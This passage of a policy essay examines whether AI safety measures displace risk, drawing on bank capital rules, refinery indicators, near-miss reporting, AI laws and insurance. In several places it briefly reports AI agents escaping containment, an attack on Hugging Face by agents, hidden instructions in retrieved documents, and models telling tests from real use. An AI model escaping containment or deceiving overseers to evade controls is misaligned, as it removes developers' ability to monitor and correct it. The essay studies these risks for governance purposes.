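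Ordinary safety training may not make the remaining danger easier to forecast. If it lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape and the forecast can still be too low. The danger in the tail was there before the training and is now smaller, so the training didn't move it there. Safety measures increase exposure to the tail only if the developer responds to good results by expanding the model's use. In the table, growing from a million uses to a billion raises the forecast for the worst input from 37% to 80% for the same model.

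### Long tasks and slow harms

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that a system can pass tests of single answers and still fail over a long interaction. For example, a user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, or an agent with a memory may store something false and later treat it as fact. The paper offers a way to classify such failures, but no new data and no estimate of how common they are.

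Testing long tasks takes a lot of computing power. The computing power needed for 3,000 tests of 10 steps each is enough for only six tests of 5,000 steps, if every step uses the same amount. If none of those six tests shows a failure, the failure rate per task could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Records of Claude Code users suggest that people may be giving agents longer tasks because they have come to trust them. But newer models can also complete longer tasks, so people would probably be assigning longer tasks even if their trust had not changed.

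Retrieval, where a system looks up documents before it answers, is a clearer case of displacement. It can reduce how many facts the system invents, but the documents may contain hidden instructions from an attacker, and readers may trust an answer because it cites a source, even if the source doesn't support it. Kasneci and Kasneci do not compare these new errors with the ones that retrieval prevents, so retrieval may still be well worth using.

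Some harms to society never appear as failures. Employees may gradually stop checking an AI system's work, or AI-written text may crowd out the independent sources that people need to check it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. In their account, satisfactory results widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. This closely matches the claim that safety measures shift danger to where it is not measured, but their graph of the process is only an illustration.

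No test of a model can detect this kind of harm, because the change is in people's behavior. An employer could look for it by planting known errors in an AI system's work every few months, much as Anthropic's research vendor planted dangerous commands. If staff caught fewer of the planted errors as the system became more reliable, that would be evidence of an offset. Wider effects, such as those on public knowledge, are much harder to measure because there may soon be no unaffected group to compare with.

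### Whether growing capability explains the gaps

More capable AI could have opened most of these gaps even if nobody had responded to safety measures. AISI's account of its own incident supports this explanation. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports AISI's finding that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

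Greater model capability is probably the main explanation for the test incidents. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, but the earliest incidents in its review date from April 2026. Testing without the public safeguards was already common practice, so the most obvious change was in what the models could do. But Anthropic had also added tests over that period, which gave its models more chances to cause harm.

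Capability and the response to safety can also combine, because a company that trusts its safeguards may train a more powerful model sooner. OpenAI restarted a paused training run in August 2026 once it had new safeguards. Gioino reports that in late September the company disclosed another escape and paused training again. If the escape came from a run that the new safeguards had made possible, both explanations are partly right.

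Timing could help separate the two explanations. If capability alone is responsible, incidents should become more common with each more capable model, whether or not its safeguards have changed. If people are also responding to safety measures, they should give agents broader permissions and longer unsupervised tasks soon after a new safeguard arrives, even when the model stays the same. A company could test this by giving a new safeguard to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early and comparing how much freedom they and the other teams allow their agents.

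## Rules that limit the offset

If a company finds that its teams loosen permissions after every new safeguard, it could forbid this. For example, it could cap what an agent may spend in a day without human approval, and keep the cap in place no matter how good the agent's record becomes. Each new safeguard would then reduce harm without increasing exposure. However, the cap would also hold back agents that really have become safer.

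### Limits that ignore measured risk

Bank regulators already use limits like this. Banks have to hold capital in proportion to their assets, weighted by risk, and most large banks estimate that risk with their own models. Brei and Gambacorta write in *Are bank capital ratios pro-cyclical?* that the weights seem not to have fully reflected banks' real risk. *Do capital requirements really reduce the riskiness of banks?* (Baena, 2023) describes two limits that depend less on the banks' estimates. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, however safe those assets look. Sweden also set a minimum risk weight of 25% for mortgages in 2014, which applied even when a bank's own model produced a lower one.

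The trading firm with capital of 10 had a value-at-risk limit that allowed a position of 215 in normal times and 429 in a calm period. If a leverage rule also capped its position at 25 times its capital, the position could grow only to 250 in the calm period. A 3% fall in prices would then cost the firm 7.5 instead of 12.9, and it would survive. But a leverage rule treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank that has reached the limit can earn more by switching to riskier assets. Regulators therefore use both kinds of limit.

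In *Notes on Risk Compensation*, Trammell suggests a similar combination of raising safety and capping capability. In the first example from his model, doubling safety work lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%, but would raise it to 78% if a rule held capability steady. The cap would also reduce the developer's expected utility by about 18%, a loss that represents the useful systems it could not deploy.

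A tax on computing power would also restrain developers regardless of their test results. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* explains that more expensive computing power improves safety if the cost of safety rises quickly with performance. If a tax led every developer in the earlier race example to halve its spending on both performance and safety, performance would fall by 29% and the odds of avoiding disaster would rise by 19%. If the cost of safety rose slowly with performance instead, the same tax could make a disaster more likely, because the cut in safety spending would matter more than the drop in performance.

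Limits that a company sets for itself are also weak because the company can loosen them when they become inconvenient. In established risk management, organizations decide how much risk is acceptable before they assess it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging AI safety practices often fit such frameworks poorly and may undermine them.

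### Safety work on systems already planned

Choosing which systems to make safer may be easier than imposing a cap. Trammell's ideal is work that makes a medium-capability system much safer if its developer was going to deploy it anyway, but doesn't do the same for a powerful system the developer was holding back.

Suppose a developer can deploy a modest system worth 2 or a powerful one worth 4, and a catastrophe is worth 0. At first, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with the modest system and 40% with the powerful one.

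| | Expected value of modest system | Expected value of powerful system | Developer deploys | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safety work | 1.8 | 1.6 | Modest | 90% |
| Work halves the modest system's risk | 1.9 | 1.6 | Modest | 95% |
| Work halves both systems' risk | 1.9 | 2.8 | Powerful | 70% |

The narrower work leads to the safer outcome, but people miss out on the powerful system's benefits. It also leaves them with a 40% chance of survival, instead of 70%, if a less careful rival deploys the powerful system anyway. Trammell also cautions that developers may already be working on the safety of systems they are about to release, so outside work on those systems is more likely to replace something they would have done themselves.

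Developers take more extra risk when they overrate a safety measure, so a commenter on Trammell's essay suggested telling people when a measure achieves less than they think. This takes little effort, though a company that sells the measure may not welcome it.

### Capital buffers that grow in good times

Banks borrow more when losses have been low for a while, so regulators created the countercyclical capital buffer. They can raise this requirement to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, or sometimes more, when credit is plentiful. They release it in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending.

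Spain introduced an early version in 2000. Banks had to set aside extra money when loan losses were below their average over the lending cycle, and could draw on it when losses rose above that average. *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) compared loans to the same firm from banks that the rule affected differently. Banks that had to set aside more cut their lending more, but within nine months firms had about as much credit as before, apparently because they had borrowed more from other lenders.

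The buffers were much more useful after the 2008 crash, when firms could not easily switch banks. In the final version of the study, Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) report that each extra percentage point of buffer added 9 percentage points to firms' credit, 6 to their employment and 1 to their chance of survival. The Florence School of Banking and Finance says the scheme had some success in smoothing credit, but not enough to prevent Spain's severe crisis.

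Later evidence also suggests that buffers are better at softening a crash than at restraining a boom. *The impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024) covers 170 banks in 25 EU countries. Raising the buffer reduced lending only briefly, and only at banks with little capital to spare. When regulators released it during the pandemic, lending growth at such banks rose by up to 0.65 percentage points for about three quarters. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international bank standards, also found that lower requirements supported lending during the pandemic.

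Buffers cost the economy little because they have only a small effect on lending in good times. But Money and Banking's *Higher capital requirements didn't slow the economy* (2014) calls similar evidence bad news for the countercyclical buffer, since a requirement that doesn't reduce lending can't do much to slow a boom.

Regulators also find it hard to recognize a boom in time. Of the 38 pre-pandemic buffer increases that Bedayo and Galán counted, only 2 met the Basel Committee's suggested rule, which depends on how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. Many other countries had built no buffer, so they had nothing to release in March 2020. Regulators have since moved towards requiring some buffer even in ordinary times. The ECB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build up resilience* examines the costs and benefits of this approach.

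Capital buffers can also displace risk. Switzerland applied one to mortgages, and *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending* (Auer, Matyunina and Ongena, 2021) found that banks responded by lending more to businesses, especially small and risky ones.

Baena compared what different banks reported about the same borrower across 400,000 lending relationships in the euro area. When a bank's buffer requirement rose by one percentage point, the default probabilities it reported fell by 2.5% to 5%. The reported figures also predicted defaults less accurately. Banks did not lower their reported probabilities for syndicated loans, which several banks make together, presumably because the other lenders would have noticed.

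For a company that uses AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a buffer is spare capacity to cope with failure. As it hands more work to agents, the company could add people to monitor them, keep backups and train enough staff to do the work by hand, even after years without an incident. If the evidence from banks applies here, this spare capacity would do little to slow the spread of agents but would reduce the damage when they fail. The company would also have to pay people who may have little to do in most years.

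### Measuring how bad rare losses could be

A value-at-risk limit can reject a position with a 2% chance of losing 10 and allow one with a 0.5% chance of losing 100. Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the losses across the worst outcomes. If "worst" means the worst 2.5%, as in the new international rules for banks' trading, the first position has an expected shortfall of 8 and the second 20. Dividing the danger among traders doesn't hide it either. Three traders with independent copies of the second position would report a total of 60, the same as a single trader holding all three.

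Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. To test a 99% value at risk, a bank counts the days on which it lost more than that amount, which should be two or three a year. To test an expected shortfall, it has to judge whether the average loss over a handful of bad days was about right, and one extreme day can change that average a lot. *In-depth introduction*, an article on expected shortfall, reports that regulators who proposed the measure still wanted to test banks' models with value at risk.

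An average can also hide how much worse the worst case is. Suppose a bank holds capital equal to three times its one-day expected shortfall. If its returns follow a normal distribution, a single day's losses will almost never wipe out that capital. But if large losses become only eight times rarer each time their size doubles, that will happen about once in 15 years. Roos concludes in *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book and fat tails* that, for portfolios with such fat tails, the new capital requirements alone would not prevent many insolvencies.

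EU banks have not yet borne the full cost of the new rules. The European Commission postponed them until January 2027, which used up its power to delay them. In June 2026 it adopted adjustments for the following three years, including a multiplier that, according to the bank lobby group AFME (2026), offsets any rise in capital requirements for market risk. The Commission said that other major jurisdictions were also expected to delay, and that it wanted to keep EU banks competitive. A government that tightened its AI rules before others did would face the same pressure.

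AI developers have a more basic problem with tail losses, because they have no record of catastrophes to average. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked each insurer what it would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium through Atlanta.

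Suppose underwriters estimate that one AI scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, and that another has a 0.1% chance and would cost $50 billion. Expected losses are $60 million a year, even though a record with no disasters would suggest zero. These figures are judgments that nobody can check until a disaster happens. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters independent, and they think the exercise could reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency.

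### Surprise tests and early signs of trouble

US counties had cleaner air on the days when monitors ran because the government published the schedule. Monitoring on random days would cost no more. If a monitor ran on a random one in six days, a factory that released extra pollution on 30 days would have only a 0.4% chance of avoiding measurement on all 30.

Inspectors can also check the measurements themselves. Baena describes a European Central Bank review that found more than 5,800 deficiencies in how 65 large lenders used their own risk models. The bank's decisions raised the lenders' risk-weighted assets by €275 billion, or 12% for the models it examined.

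Surprise is harder to achieve with AI models, which can sometimes distinguish tests from real use even when the tests are unannounced. Testers would have to vary the tasks, keep some secret and copy real working conditions closely. But results from changing tests are harder to compare over time, secret tests are harder for outsiders to criticize, and realistic tests are more likely to harm someone if containment fails.

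The oil industry needed a different kind of measure after the Texas City explosion, because injury rates had said so little about the risk of a major accident. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts warning signs into four tiers. Companies could track AI systems in much the same way:

| Tier | At a refinery | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
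| 1 | Major leak, fire or explosion | Agent causes serious harm |
| 2 | Smaller leak | Agent causes minor harm |
| 3 | A safety system has to act, or equipment exceeds its limits | Guardrail blocks a dangerous action |
| 4 | Overdue inspections or training | Unread alerts or overdue reviews of permissions |

Tiers 3 and 4 are leading indicators, which can get worse before anyone is hurt. At Texas City, liquid rose above its gauge during most startups, which would have counted under tier 3, and the share of safety tasks completed was falling, which would have counted under tier 4. But under the standard, only tiers 1 and 2 are meant for public reporting, so outsiders see the least of the earliest warnings. Collecting tier 3 and 4 data also takes staff time, and a manager whose bonus depends on the data may mark tasks complete without doing them properly. Major accidents are also too rare for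 anyone to say with confidence how many the standard has prevented.

### Reporting near misses

Leading indicators come from records that a company already knows it should keep. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation also collects mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes names from reports, and pilots can trust it more easily because it is not the aviation regulator.

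The system waives some punishment in exchange for information. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can show that a type of mistake happens but not how often. The system is also one of many changes that made flying safer, so its effect is hard to measure.

Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Sharing would probably help, since in July 2026 Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Companies may still hesitate to report a near miss if the report could lead to a lawsuit or teach attackers a new method.

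### What AI laws count

AI laws address serious incidents more than near misses or exposure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The term covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in that way.

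SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. But they don't have to report how many agents they run or what those agents have permission to do, so a company could comply even if its exposure grew tenfold.

New York modeled its RAISE Act largely on California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and, according to The Paypers, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Faster reports help other companies protect themselves, but they still arrive after something has gone wrong.

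Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could examine permissions, monitoring and internal use that never appear in an incident report. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework will miss whatever the framework leaves out.

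The EU comes closest to counting exposure. Under its AI Act, a model's number of users and degree of autonomy help determine whether it poses a "systemic risk" and must meet stricter requirements. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. These evaluations could provide the second, independent measure that would reveal displacement. But the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so one could argue that it doesn't cover an internal prototype.

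Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that the act's definition of systemic risk largely ignores how failures can spread between connected systems. They want regulators to be able to act before harm occurs, as governments do when they close borders early in a pandemic. But regulators acting on so little information will sometimes delay systems that would have been harmless and useful.

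All of these rules take up staff time that could go into other safety work. Extending them to cover exposure might add fairly little work, since companies already log much of what their agents do. A regulator could ask for the hours that agents work unsupervised, the largest payment they can make and the number of staff who monitor them. Companies would probably object that such figures reveal trade secrets, so the regulator might have to keep them confidential.

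### Whether insurance would help

Insurers could charge companies for the risks they take without waiting for a regulator to act. Suppose giving its agents broader permissions would earn a company $30,000 a year but add $50,000 to its expected losses. Without insurance, the company should refuse. With full cover at a fixed premium, it will accept, because the insurer bears the extra loss. If the broader permissions raise the premium by $50,000, it will refuse. Insurance can therefore discourage or encourage risk, depending on whether the insurer notices the change and charges for it.

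Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents currently sits in existing policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They recommend that insurers price cover using test results, details of each system's safeguards and data on how customers use AI. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, as evidence that insurers can raise safety standards.

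Their proposal would also increase exposure, as they intend. More than 90% of business leaders in one survey wanted insurance designed for advanced AI, and many have held back from using it because they fear its mistakes. Insurance would let them go ahead. The extra use may be well worth it for society if the premiums are right. But premiums based on past claims would fall after quiet years, much as a value-at-risk limit loosens when markets are calm. Premiums based on tests would miss whatever the tests miss. A premium also reflects only the losses that someone can claim for, so harm to people who can't sue would not raise it.

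The largest losses are the hardest to insure. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues suggest government support, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers. Government support would put part of the risk on taxpayers, which gives developers less reason to be careful unless they pay for that support in advance.

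Insurance might even cause mass shutdowns of AI agents, similar to the forced sales that make financial crises worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft. If businesses came to depend on AI insurance and insurers withdrew it after a disaster, many businesses would have to switch off their agents at the same time, including agents that had worked safely.
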